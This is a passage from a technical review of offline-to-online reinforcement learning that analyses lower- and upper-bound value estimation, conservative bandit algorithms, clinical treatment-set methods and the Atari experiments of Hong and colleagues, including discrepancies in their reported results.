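Hong and colleagues prove two theorems about lower bounds, both for problems small enough to store every estimate in a table. Theorem 6.1 is about the count-based update. For any δ, there is a positive α such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned lower bounds are at most $Q^*$ for all states and actions simultaneously.

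The proof first shows that the estimates satisfy L(s,a) ≤ r(s,a) + γE[M(s′)], which the many-step derivation needs. When the theorem applies, the policy's value from state s is at least M(s) − ε/(1 − γ). The theorem best supports the slack version of the rule, with a slack small enough to keep the total loss acceptable.

The theorem gives a designer little help in setting α, because the proof requires α to be at least the square root of a term that it doesn't give exactly. That term grows slowly with the number of states, the length of the task and the size of the dataset. With a smaller α, a bound labelled δ = 0.05 might fail more than 5% of the time. The proof also relies on a result about actions with at least one sample. For actions without samples, the claim holds only if their starting values are already valid lower bounds.

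The many-step derivation also assumes that δ stays the same, but in equation 9 it is redrawn before each decision. If δ increases, the lower bounds in the next state rise, so the sum is no worse. If δ decreases, the best lower bound in the next state falls below the one used in the previous step, and the difference adds to the permitted loss.

Theorem 6.2 gives the weaker guarantee for the update with a penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate in each state is at most that state's optimal value. This is enough for an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, and the proof establishes the condition for that action.

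The theorem allows the estimates of other actions to be badly wrong, though. Suppose a state's optimal value is 9, the highest estimate is 8, and another action has an estimate of 7.5 but is worth only 3. The theorem holds, since 8 is less than 9. With β = 0.9 the threshold is 7.2, so the action worth 3 passes. If its upper bound is the highest, the agent takes it, and even the one-step guarantee fails.

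The α in Theorem 6.2 is also harder to choose. It must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the sampling error, and the penalty on the best action depends on how much more often the favouring policy π takes it than the behaviour policy did. If π takes the best action 95% of the time and the behaviour policy took it 10% of the time, the proof requires an α of at least 0.37 times the square root of the unspecified term. If the behaviour policy took it 90% of the time, the multiple rises to 19. The multiple grows without limit as the two policies approach each other, so the theorem requires the most caution in states where the data already show good behaviour.

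Neither theorem covers the upper bounds. Their count-based update mirrors the one for lower bounds, so a similar proof should work in the tabular case, but Hong and colleagues don't state one. The policy's guaranteed minimum return doesn't depend on the upper bounds, so errors in them can't invalidate it. They do affect how well the optimistic rule chooses actions. If the upper bounds hold and the filter has admitted the best action, the chosen action's upper bound is at least as high as the best action's $Q^*$, and the loss on that decision is no more than the width of the chosen action's interval. If the filter has excluded the best action, this argument doesn't apply.

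Both theorems are about tabular value functions, but the Atari experiments use neural networks. Hong and colleagues leave open whether the values learned by a network are still lower bounds.

### Limiting the total loss in clinical decision support

A similar problem arises when systems that recommend treatments offer doctors a choice. In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2011) propose giving the doctor a set of nearly equivalent actions in each state, so that the doctor can consider side effects or costs that the reward leaves out. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) learn such sets from data in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*.

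Both papers judge a set by its worst case, in which someone picks the worst permitted action in every state:

$$V^\Pi(s) = \min_{a\in\Pi(s)}\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\Pi(s')]\right\}$$

They then require this value to be at least a fraction $\beta$ of the optimal value in every state, or $V^\Pi(s) \ge \beta V^*(s)$ in the notation of the thresholded rule. This limits the total loss, whereas the thresholded rule limits the loss per decision.

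Tang and colleagues reject the obvious filter, which admits every action with $Q^*(s,a) \ge \beta V^*(s)$, because $Q^*$ assumes optimal choices later, while the doctor may choose any permitted action at each later step. The filter in the thresholded rule has the same form, with lower bounds in place of exact values, so the problem would remain even with perfect value estimates.

Milani Fard and Pineau also show that a state-by-state check isn't enough to find all the safe sets of choices. Combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. For example, suppose two successive decisions each offer an alternative that reduces the total value by 4%, and the limit is 5%. Permitting either alternative alone is safe, but permitting both allows a loss of 8%. The running time of their exact search for the largest safe set grows exponentially with problem size, though they consider it practical for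 a few hundred state-action pairs.

Checking a given collection is much easier. Milani Fard and Pineau reverse the sign of every reward and find the best policy that uses only permitted actions, which is the worst such policy for the original rewards. A designer with a good model of the environment could do the same with the thresholded rule's admitted sets. This would give a floor that holds however wrong the upper bounds are. In the collect-or-wait example, the floor would be zero.

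They also give a stricter filter that can safely check each state separately. It admits an action only if

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\beta\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \ge \beta V^*(s)$$

This filter differs from the obvious one in having an extra β on the left, which allows for losses after the current decision. Under this filter, waiting scores 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, less than the required 0.9, so it is excluded. The same would be true for any positive β.

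The same idea would work with lower bounds. If M replaces $V^*$ in this filter, adding up the rewards as before shows that the resulting policy earns at least βM(s), however close γ is to 1. Neither paper makes this change, which requires separate estimates of the immediate reward and the next state's bounds, with a margin for sampling error. When rewards are never negative and the lower bounds meet the earlier condition, the action with the highest lower bound always passes the filter, apart from that margin.

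The price is that very few other actions may qualify. Rearranging the filter gives

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) \le \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,r(s,a)$$

With β = 0.9, an action can be worse than the best one by at most a ninth of its immediate reward. If all the reward comes at the end, every earlier action has to be optimal.

This explains why the strict filter found no alternative routes in Tang and colleagues' tests on FrozenLake, an 8-by-8 grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and between 0.001 and 0.004 for each move. With β = 0.95, the filter allows a move to be at most about 0.0002 worse than the best move.

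Tang and colleagues' near-greedy method compares the worst-case value of each action with the threshold. It accounts for the later losses that the current sets permit, instead of assuming the largest loss the limit allows. On FrozenLake, it stayed within the limit for all the settings they show. The obvious filter broke the limit for permitted losses of up to 4% and offered only slightly more choice.

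When a task has loops, however, there may be no set of actions that satisfies the near-greedy definition. Tang and colleagues describe a task with two states, γ = 0.9 and a required share of 80%. In the state next to the goal, the agent can move right and earn 1, or move left and come back. If the set excludes "left", going left once is worth 0.81, which is above the required 0.8, so the set should include it. But including it lets the agent move back and forth forever, which makes "left" worth 0 in the worst case, so the set should exclude it.

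When the agent can't return to earlier states and rewards are never negative, there is provably exactly one solution, and the method is proven to find it. In a small task with loops and γ = 0.9, a version of the method given a model of the environment converged for permitted losses of up to 10% but not for 20%. Adding the number of visits to each state's description would remove the loops, because the agent could never return to the same combination of state and visit count.

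They also applied the near-greedy method to the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Every four hours, the agent chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, earning 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. With a permitted loss of 5%, half the states had more than one recommended treatment. One statistical method valued the resulting policy at 84.3, which is 8% below its value of 91.6 for the estimated optimal policy, and another valued it at 89.7, which is 3% below 92.2. These figures average over the recommended treatments and come from old records, so they don't test the worst case.

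Tang and colleagues set the permitted loss as a fraction of the value rather than a fixed amount, because the same loss could be devastating for a sick patient and minor for a healthy one. The loss that a fraction permits depends on the zero point of the rewards. Ignoring discounting, a patient with a 95% chance of survival has a value of 90, so a 5% threshold permits a loss of 4.5, or 2.25 percentage points of survival. A patient with a 55% chance has a value of 10, and the permitted loss is only a quarter of a percentage point. Tang and colleagues found more recommended treatments per state among healthier patients and suggested that the choice of treatment matters less when a patient is stable. The threshold may account for part of this difference, because it permits a larger loss for healthier patients.

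## Proofs and simulations about an agent that keeps learning

An agent that learns as it acts may correct a small loss that a fixed policy could repeat at every step. Each choice adds a sample, which narrows the chosen action's interval and can change the next choice.

The theory of such agents is sharpest for bandits, where estimates don't have to account for later states. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* introduces offline learning through bandits because they contain two of its central difficulties, limited data and distribution shift. Several bandit algorithms combine a test on lower bounds with a choice by upper bounds, as the thresholded rule does.

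### A budget for exploration

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. Its current version is the baseline, with a known average reward of $\mu_0$. After every round $t$, the mean rewards of the actions taken so far must add up to at least $(1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline's reward the company is willing to give up, in this case 0.1.

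Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the action u with the highest upper bound. It takes u only if

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} L(a_s) + L(u) \ge (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0$$

where L(a) is the current lower bound of an action and $a_s$ is the action taken in round s. For the baseline, L is simply $\mu_0$. If the test fails, the agent takes the baseline, which adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to its surplus. Wu and colleagues call this surplus the budget.

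Suppose $\mu_0$ is 0.5 and mean rewards are never negative, so an untried alternative has a lower bound of 0. Nine rounds of the baseline earn 4.5 on average. The requirement for ten rounds is 0.9 × 10 × 0.5, which is also 4.5, so the agent can try the alternative in round 10 even if that round earns nothing. In general, the first such trial comes in round 1/α. As long as the alternatives' lower bounds stay at zero, the agent can spend one round in ten on them.

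Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm meets the requirement in every round and its regret over n rounds is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{nKL_n} + \frac{KL_n}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

for K alternatives, where $L_n$ grows very slowly with n. The first term is the regret of an ordinary optimistic agent and the second is the price of the constraint. A simpler plan would be to take the baseline until the surplus covers the worst losses that optimism could cause, and then explore freely. That plan multiplies the optimistic agent's worst-case regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example, instead of adding a separate term.

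No algorithm can improve on Conservative UCB's worst-case regret by more than a logarithmic factor while meeting the constraint, even if the constraint applies only to the final total. In simulations with a baseline of 0.5, one better action at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, Conservative UCB with α = 0.1 eventually did nearly as well as unconstrained optimism. An algorithm that had to meet the constraint only at the end had much lower regret but broke the constraint in early rounds.

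*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to linear bandits, where an action's mean reward is a weighted sum of known features and the agent learns the weights. The paper proves a limit on the total reward lost to caution that doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

### Choosing among all the actions that pass

Conservative UCB tests only the action with the highest upper bound, so it can fall back on the baseline even when another alternative would have passed. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) presents CLUCB2, an algorithm that tests every alternative. It takes the action with the highest upper bound among those that pass, unless the baseline's known value is higher.

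To compare this with the thresholded rule, write S for the surplus that the agent's lower bounds guarantee so far. The earlier test then becomes

$$L(a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0 - S$$

In the first round S is zero, so this is the thresholded rule's filter with β = 1 − α and the baseline's known value in place of the best lower bound. (The match is exact for a variant, CUCB-S, which applies the new choice to the old test. The full CLUCB2 also subtracts a margin for luck in past rewards, which isn't zero even in the first round.)

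In the four-action example, suppose the baseline is a fifth action with a known value of 8, and α is 0.1. The required lower bound is 7.2, and three methods make three different choices:

| Method | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | Baseline | It tests only C, whose lower bound of 2.5 fails |
| Highest lower bound | A | A's lower bound of 8.00 is the best |
| CLUCB2 | B | A and B pass, and B's upper bound of 9.95 is higher |

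Garcelon and colleagues draw the same contrast with three alternatives and a baseline. Taking the baseline builds a surplus but gives the agent no information about the alternatives. Taking the action with the highest lower bound can build the surplus faster, and Wu and colleagues suggest it as a practical improvement. However, that action may be a poor choice for exploration. CLUCB2 is designed to both build the surplus and explore, for the same reason that the thresholded rule selects B over A.

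The proof gives only limited support to this choice. For actions with d features, CLUCB2's regret after n rounds is at most of the order

$$d\sqrt{n}\,\log n + \frac{\Delta\,d^2}{(\alpha\mu_{min})^2}$$

with further logarithmic factors in the second term. Δ is the largest gap between the best action and the baseline, and $\mu_{min}$ is the baseline's lowest mean reward. Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm has a bound of the same order. Garcelon and colleagues argue that the new choice does no harm, because an action that replaces the baseline always has an upper bound at least as high as the baseline's value. They could not prove that it helps.

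Their experiments provide more direct evidence. CLUCB2 also has a tighter test, which counts the rewards that the agent actually received, minus the margin for luck, instead of adding up lower bounds. Garcelon and colleagues measured the effect of each change separately:

| Simulated problem | Tighter test alone | New choice alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions with separate means | 43% less regret | 12% less | 51% less |
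| 30 actions with 100 shared features | Not stated | 38% less | About 38% less |

For each kind of problem they generated 70 random cases, and these figures come from the case where the full algorithm helped least. On the problem with separate means, choosing the highest lower bound worked much worse than the new choice. In 38.7% of the first 5,000 rounds of another linear test, the agent took an admitted action that was neither the baseline nor the most optimistic one, so the new choice often made a difference. On a dataset of joke ratings, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline, CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm.

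More recent simulations found no such gain. In *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, Cheng (2026) gave agents 20 past observations and then 200 rounds, with 32 new candidates in each. Agents that tested only the most optimistic candidate earned 1.0124 times the baseline's reward, while agents that took the best of all the candidates that passed the same test earned 1.0121 times the baseline's reward. When all the past observations came from the baseline, the figures were 1.0025 and 1.0011. Cheng explains that the two kinds of agent collect different data, so a wider choice in one round need not lead to more reward overall. The runs were also much shorter than the million rounds in Garcelon and colleagues' first experiment, so exploration had less time to increase reward.

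The test itself mattered far more in Cheng's simulations. If the baseline's value is uncertain too, a cautious agent might compare a candidate's lower bound with the baseline's upper bound. Suppose the candidate and the baseline are identical, with bounds of 0.4 and 0.6, and the candidate must be worth at least 95% as much as the baseline. The candidate is certain to meet this requirement, but it fails the test because 0.4 is less than 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Cheng's method bounds the difference between the two values, so the uncertainty they share cancels out. This cut the share of rounds in which the agent fell back on the baseline from 88.2% to 19.4%, and raised its reward from 1.0084 to 1.0557 times the baseline's. An agent with no safety test earned 1.0613 times the baseline's reward.

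The thresholded rule compares one lower bound with another, so it would admit both of these identical actions. But it doesn't account for how the errors in the two estimates are related. A bound on the difference between the actions' values would be a firmer basis for excluding or admitting an action.

### Actions with no data

A budget and a per-step threshold affect an untried action very differently. If rewards are never negative, the action's lower bound is 0. The thresholded rule requires an action's lower bound to be at least β times the best lower bound, so it excludes the untried action whenever β and the best lower bound are both positive. The agent then never tries the action, so the action's lower bound stays at 0 and the rule keeps excluding it.

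With a budget, the requirement falls as the surplus grows. In the website example, it starts at 0.45 and drops by 0.05 each time the agent plays the baseline, so after nine rounds it reaches zero and the untried action meets it.

The thresholded rule can also exclude an action permanently after a few samples, as with C in the four-action example when β is 0.9. Further samples of A and B tend to raise the requirement, while C's bound can't improve without new samples of C. Drawing a larger δ can readmit C at a lower β, but it doesn't help an action with no samples. The slack version doesn't solve the problem either, because ε has to be at least as large as the best lower bound to admit an untried action. Every action with a lower bound of zero or more then passes, and the agent is a pure optimist.

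A designer may want this exclusion because a budget protects only the total reward, so the agent can take a terrible action once it has built up enough surplus. That is acceptable for a company that cares about its yearly revenue, but not in medicine, where good results for nine patients don't make up for harming the tenth. Some bandit algorithms therefore apply the constraint to every round separately. For example, *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each action's mean reward to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's in that round, regardless of any surplus from earlier rounds.

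An agent with such a constraint can still learn about untried actions if actions share features, because sampling one action narrows the intervals for the others. Safe Bayesian optimisation makes a similar assumption about neighbouring settings. CCVL's network may also generalise between actions, though without a guarantee.

### When only one choice remains

Excluding untried actions seems most sensible when the agent has no time left to explore. Yet worst-case regret doesn't support even this. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study agents that make a single choice from a fixed dataset by taking the action with the highest value of

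$$\text{mean} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A negative c makes the agent pessimistic, a positive c makes it optimistic, and at zero it simply compares averages. With k actions and at least $n_{min}$ samples of each, every such agent has a worst-case regret of at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{n_{min}}}$$

provided that c is no larger in size than the constant in the confidence interval, and δ is suitably small. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than this by more than a logarithmic factor.

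The three kinds of agent tie because the worst case depends on the action with the fewest samples, which could be very good or very bad. A pessimist loses by rejecting it when it is the best action, and an optimist loses about as much by taking it when it is bad.

The thresholded rule also ties with them, by a short argument not in Xiao and colleagues' paper. Suppose all the bounds hold and at least one action qualifies. If the filter admits the best action, the loss is at most the width of the chosen action's interval, as with a fixed policy. If the filter excludes the best action, the chosen action has a higher lower bound than the best action, so the loss is less than the width of the best action's interval. In both cases the loss is at most the width of the widest interval, whatever the value of β, so a designer can't use worst-case regret to choose between values of β.

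On particular problems, the agents can perform very differently. Suppose the behaviour policy sampled some actions many times and the others rarely. A pessimist does well if the well-sampled actions include a good one. An optimist can be sure of doing well only if they include all the bad ones, which is a much stricter condition. If a random half of the actions is well sampled, pessimism has the lower regret bound with probability at least 1/2 for two actions, 5/6 for four and more than 99% for ten. In simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism did best also rose quickly towards 100% as the number of actions grew.

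Xiao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can be close to the best possible on every problem. To distinguish between the three agents, they divide the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. By this standard, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while optimism and comparing averages can be arbitrarily worse. The standard gives more weight to problems where the dataset has a lot of information about the best action. The result therefore supports pessimism strongly if the behaviour policy was competent, but only weakly if the best action may be missing from the data.

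### Switching between pessimism and optimism

Optimism becomes the better principle when enough choices remain, and the number needed depends on the data. OTO ("offline to online"), an algorithm by Sentenac and colleagues, chooses between optimism and pessimism in each round.

OTO needs no outside baseline. It takes the best lower bound in the offline data, $M_0$, and subtracts an allowance c to get a benchmark g = $M_0$ − c. In round t of T, its budget is

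$$B(t) = \sum_{s\in\mathcal O}\big(L(a_s)-g\big) + L(u) - g + c\,(P + T - t)$$

where 𝒪 is the set of earlier rounds in which the agent took the most optimistic action, u is the most optimistic action now, and P is the number of pessimistic rounds so far. If the budget is positive, the agent takes u. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest lower bound.

Each pessimistic round adds at least c to the agent's margin over the benchmark. The last term counts both the pessimistic rounds already played and those the agent could still play, so the agent can rely on margin it could gain later and explore early, when the information is most useful. If the agent doesn't know the horizon, it starts with T = 2 and doubles T whenever the rounds run out.

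The allowance depends on how uncertain the data leave the behaviour policy's average reward. For K actions, with $m_i$ samples of action i and m samples in total, it is

$$c = \rho w, \qquad w = \frac{\sum_i\sqrt{m_i}}{m}\sqrt{2\log(K/\delta)}$$

The designer sets ρ. At zero the agent is a pure pessimist, and a large ρ makes it behave like an optimist.

Sentenac and colleagues prove two guarantees that hold simultaneously with high probability. An agent that knows the horizon loses at most (1 + ρ)w per round compared with the behaviour policy. Its regret compared with always taking the best action is at most an optimist's regret bound plus about 12K log(K/δ)/c. A larger allowance weakens the first guarantee and strengthens the second. They expect the idea to extend to problems with many states, but their proofs cover only bandits.

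Sentenac and colleagues tested OTO on two simulated problems, each with 20 actions and 2,000 offline samples: 200 of each of the first ten actions and none of the other ten. Every reward is 0 or 1, and the sampled actions give a reward of 1 half the time. In the first problem, all the unsampled actions give 1 a quarter of the time, while in the second, one of them gives 1 three quarters of the time. Each agent played 200 or 2,000 rounds, and they repeated each combination 200 times with ρ = 0.2.

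Pessimism had the lower regret on the first problem over both horizons, and on the second over 200 rounds. Optimism did far better on the second problem over 2,000 rounds. OTO began optimistically each time. In the three cases where pessimism did better, OTO's budget ran out and it switched to pessimism for the rest of the run. In the fourth, it found the better action and its budget stayed positive, so it never switched. When the agent didn't know the horizon, it behaved similarly overall, but it explored in phases and lost some performance to unnecessary pessimistic rounds.

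The guarantees are too loose to explain these results. With T = 2,000 and δ = 1/T², w is 0.43, so the first guarantee allows a loss of 0.51 per round, which is more than the 0.5 that the behaviour policy earns. A hundred times as much offline data would reduce the allowed loss to 0.05 per round. The second guarantee has an extra term of about 51,000, although even the worst agent could lose only 1,000 over the whole run. On problems of this size, the evidence for OTO therefore comes from the simulations.

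### The thresholded rule on the same problems

Sentenac and colleagues did not test the thresholded rule, but its regret on their problems is easy to calculate. For an action with 200 samples, the half-width over a 2,000-round horizon is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(20\times 2000^2)}{2\times 200}} \approx 0.21$$

The sampled actions therefore have lower bounds of about 0.29, while the untried ones have 0. Any positive β excludes all the untried actions. On the second problem, the agent loses 0.25 per round, or 500 over 2,000 rounds, by taking actions worth 0.5 instead of the one worth 0.75.

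The table compares this with a pure optimist. These are calculations, not simulation results, and they assume that every observed average equals the true mean:

| Best action | Rounds | Regret of the thresholded rule | Regret of an optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 200 | 0 | 50 |
| Sampled | 2,000 | 0 | 134 |
| Untried | 200 | 50 | 52 |
| Untried | 2,000 | 500 | 125 |

A pure pessimist would have the same regret as the thresholded rule in all four cases. The rule's optimism has no effect here because all the actions it admits have the same value.

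This would change if the dataset also contained 38 samples of the best action. Its lower bound would then be 0.26, just high enough to be admitted with β = 0.9. It would have the highest upper bound of the admitted actions, so the agent would take it in every round and lose nothing. A pessimist would still prefer the other sampled actions, whose lower bounds are 0.29, and lose 500. With 43 samples, the pessimist would also choose the best action.

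With β = 0.9, the thresholded rule improves on pessimism only if the dataset contains between 38 and 42 samples of the best action. With β = 0.5, the range is 25 to 42. With fewer samples the rule excludes the best action, and with more, pessimism already chooses it. Lowering β widens the range, but even with β close to zero the rule requires at least 17 samples, because with fewer the lower bound is zero or less. The range would differ on other problems, but the example shows that the rule's advantage depends on the dataset containing some evidence about the best action, and not too much.

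### Choosing between advertising models

Sentenac and colleagues also tested OTO on more realistic data, over 11 million records of mobile advertisements from the company Avazu. The actions were models that predict whether someone will click on an advertisement. In each round, the chosen model picked the most promising of ten advertisements and earned a reward of 1 if the record showed a click. The offline data came from 30,000 rounds with a single model. Six new models then became available, and the agent had 3,000 or 300,000 rounds to choose among all seven.

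When one of the new models was better than the old one, pessimism earned more over the short horizon and optimism earned more over the long one. When all the new models were worse, pessimism earned more over both horizons, though its lead shrank over time. OTO's total was close to the better of the two totals in every case, and was nearly the same for ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 1.

The thresholded rule would keep the old model in every round, as long as that model's lower bound stayed above zero. That would be right if the new models were worse, but if one were better, the company would miss out on the improvement in all 300,000 rounds.

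Sentenac and colleagues also tried a more familiar way to choose a model, which did worse than all three algorithms. They set aside part of the records that the old model had produced and picked the model that best predicted clicks on them. The chosen model predicted well for the advertisements that the old model tended to select, but not for the wider range that it had to choose from in use.

### When actions share features

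The seven models in the advertising test have separate averages, so trying one gives no information about the others. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends OTO to actions with shared features. Its algorithm, LinOtO, treats the pessimistic action as the safe baseline and saves a budget much as OTO does. LinOtO's regret bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of actions, which is a large advantage when there are many similar actions.

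In simulations with 100 actions and 20 features, the offline data had ten samples of each of ten actions, none of them the best. LinOtO stayed close to a pessimistic algorithm over 1,000 rounds. Over 8,000 rounds, it explored enough for its regret to level off like that of an optimistic algorithm, while the pessimistic algorithm's regret grew linearly. When the dataset included the best action, the pessimistic algorithm found it immediately and performed best. The results are averages over only five runs.

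Sharing features would reduce but not remove the thresholded rule's problem with untried actions. Ten sampled actions can reveal the effects of at most ten independent combinations of the 20 features. An untried action that depends mainly on the other combinations would still have a very low lower bound, so a per-step threshold would exclude it.

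## Experiments with the rule's own method: a gridworld and Atari games

Hong and colleagues (ICLR 2023) tested CCVL in a small gridworld and on Atari games. These experiments are the only direct evidence about the thresholded rule, but most of them don't use it. In the gridworld and the main Atari study, the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound and adapts δ as it plays. Only a smaller study of online fine-tuning on five games uses upper bounds.

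### A gridworld with lava

The gridworld is 8 by 8 squares, with a start, a goal, walls and lava. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and an agent that enters the lava receives no reward for the rest of the episode. The dataset has 2,500 samples from a behaviour policy that took the optimal action half the time and a random one otherwise. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction during data collection, and a 15% chance in the test.

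The change makes short routes beside the lava more attractive. For example, if every unintended move there led into the lava, an agent would survive four steps 24% of the time at the training rate and 52% at the test rate.

CQL acted too cautiously when its penalty strength α was 0.2 or more. With large values of α, it took a long route that was common in the dataset. CCVL did much better at these settings because it could change δ. With α = 0.2, CCVL became less cautious over ten test episodes. In an example with a large α, it eventually took the optimal route.

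The test favors an agent that can become less cautious, because the environment is safer than the data suggest. Hong and colleagues chose the test for this reason, and they don't report one in which slipping becomes more common.

The change in slipping is also different from the uncertainty that δ is meant to describe, which comes from having only a limited sample from the environment with 30% slipping. With unlimited data, the lower bounds for every δ would converge on the correct values for that environment, and changing δ would no longer help the agent adapt to 15% slipping. CCVL succeeded here partly because its data were limited enough for different values of δ to give different policies.

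### Seventeen Atari games

The Atari data are records from the training of DQN, an early deep Q-learning agent. Hong and colleagues used three datasets for each of 17 games: a random 1% of the records, a random 5%, and the first 10%, recorded while DQN was still learning the basics. The games repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which makes the outcomes random.

A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to DQN. The overall score is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results to keep a few extreme games from dominating. Hong and colleagues compared CCVL with CQL, a random-ensemble method called REM, and two variants of CCVL. Fixed-CCVL keeps the δ that fit the data best during training. AEVL replaces the δ input with an ensemble of separately trained networks and chooses among them as it plays.

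| Dataset | REM | CQL | AEVL | Fixed-CCVL | CCVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 16.5 | 56.9 | 15.2 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| Random 5% | 60.2 | 105.7 | 57.2 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10% | 73.8 | 65.8 | 75.3 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

CCVL has the highest score on every dataset, but its lead over the next-best method is always small. On the 1% data, its 95% confidence interval (51.8 to 65.6) contains all of CQL's (52.5 to 61.2). On the first 10%, CCVL's interval (69.1 to 87.2) is just above CQL's, which ends at 68.3, but contains all of REM's.

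Three of the published intervals don't contain their own scores. On the 5% data, REM scores 60.2 with an interval of 101.9 to 110.9, while CQL scores 105.7 with an interval of 55.8 to 65.1. Hong and colleagues took these results from *DR3* (2021), a paper about making deep Q-learning more stable, where the two intervals are the other way round. On the 1% data, AEVL scores 15.2 with an interval of 53.0 to 60.8, and this mismatch remains unexplained. The errors appear in both the PDF and the HTML version of Hong and colleagues' paper, so file conversion didn't cause them.

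A more important problem is that Hong and colleagues label all the figures as final performance, but the REM and CQL figures are averages over all of training. According to *DR3*, CQL's final score on the 1% data was 61.6, higher than CCVL's 59.1, although the interval is wide (39.1 to 71.5). On the 5% data, CQL's final score was 100.2, and using it would instead increase CCVL's lead.

The results for individual games do use final scores for REM and CQL, and they are more favorable to CCVL. Its average return is higher than CQL's in 15 of the 17 games on the 1% data, 13 on the 5% data and 14 on the first 10%. Converting the 1% averages to the common scale and taking the middle nine games gives about 67 for CCVL and 55 for CQL. These figures differ from the published overall scores, which combine individual runs. Some wins are tiny, such as 9,170 points against 9,163 in Qbert, where the standard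 deviation between runs is about 1,000. Overall, CCVL probably has a modest advantage over CQL.

The comparison with Fixed-CCVL suggests that adapting δ helps. The gain is 2.9 points on the 1% data, 4.2 on the 5% data and 13.1 on the first 10%, and the intervals overlap in all but the last case. The comparison with AEVL is harder to interpret, because AEVL's scores are close to REM's on every dataset. The gap between CCVL and AEVL may therefore come from the difference between ensembles and CQL-style penalties in general, though Hong and colleagues take it as support for their objection to ordinary ensembles.

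These results support one part of the thresholded rule, the adaptive δ. They provide no evidence about choosing by upper bounds, because the agents didn't do so.

### Fine-tuning on five games

For the fine-tuning study, Hong and colleagues first trained REM, CQL and CCVL on the 1% data. Each agent then continued to learn by playing. The table gives scores before and after this online training, with the gain in brackets:

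| Game | REM | CQL | CCVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 4.3 → 45.2 (+40.9) | 18.6 → 52.7 (+34.1) | 25.9 → 159.5 (+133.6) |
| Breakout | 1.2 → 204.2 (+203.0) | 2.8 → 193.7 (+190.9) | 2.7 → 202.7 (+200.0) |
| Pong | 36.4 → 113.4 (+77.0) | 100.0 → 111.6 (+11.6) | 105.2 → 117.9 (+12.7) |
| Seaquest | 13.9 → 51.2 (+37.3) | 24.0 → 60.7 (+36.7) | 30.9 → 77.8 (+46.9) |
| Qbert | 3.4 → 120.4 (+117.0) | 111.2 → 118.9 (+7.7) | 111.3 → 139.7 (+28.4) |

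CCVL finishes first in every game except Breakout, where REM is slightly ahead. REM also improves more than CCVL in Breakout, Pong and Qbert, though it starts lower in all three. REM doesn't use upper bounds, so an agent can improve a great deal online without them.

Hong and colleagues attribute CQL's small gains to its conservatism, which discourages exploration. Pong is weak evidence for this because CQL starts at 100 on this scale and a perfect game, worth 21 points, scores only about 119. All three methods finish within three points of a perfect game. Qbert is a better comparison because CQL and CCVL start almost level and CCVL gains nearly four times as much.

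Asterix accounts for two thirds of CCVL's total lead over CQL across the five games. Hong and colleagues give no confidence intervals or number of runs for this study. A rough guide to the noise is the standard deviation between CCVL's runs in the offline results with the most similar average returns, which is about 42 points for Asterix, 30 for Qbert and 29 for Seaquest. After fine-tuning, CCVL leads the next-best method by 107, 19 and 17 points respectively. If each method had five runs, as in the offline study, the lead in Asterix is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two could be.

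The study's starting scores for Breakout seem to be about ten times too low. The published scores are 1.2, 2.8 and 2.7, but the offline returns of 14.3, 32.0 and 31.2 points correspond to scores of 12.5, 29.6 and 28.9 on the scale in *DR3*. REM still gains the most with the higher starting scores.

The length of the online training is ambiguous too. Hong and colleagues describe it both as 625,000 steps of online learning and as 625,000 gradient steps. Their agents update the network once every four game steps, so 625,000 gradient steps would take 2.5 million game steps.

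*DR3* lists these five games as the standard ones for tuning an algorithm's settings. If Hong and colleagues also tuned CCVL on them, the results may overstate how well CCVL would do on other games.

### Did the agent use the thresholded rule?

Hong and colleagues present the fine-tuning study as a test of the method with both bounds, and their section on equation 9 refers readers to it. However, they describe the agent's behaviour only as "using upper-bounds for online exploration", which could mean either the thresholded rule or taking the action with the highest upper bound. They don't report the value of β, and a small enough β would make the two rules almost the same.

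In Pong, the agent can't have used equation 9 exactly as written unless its best lower bound was never negative or β was 1, because it would otherwise have reached states where no action qualified. CCVL's average return before fine-tuning was 15.8, so it lost about five points per game, and even the best action may have a negative lower bound shortly before a lost point. The implementation may have included a fallback action or a different threshold, but the paper doesn't describe either.

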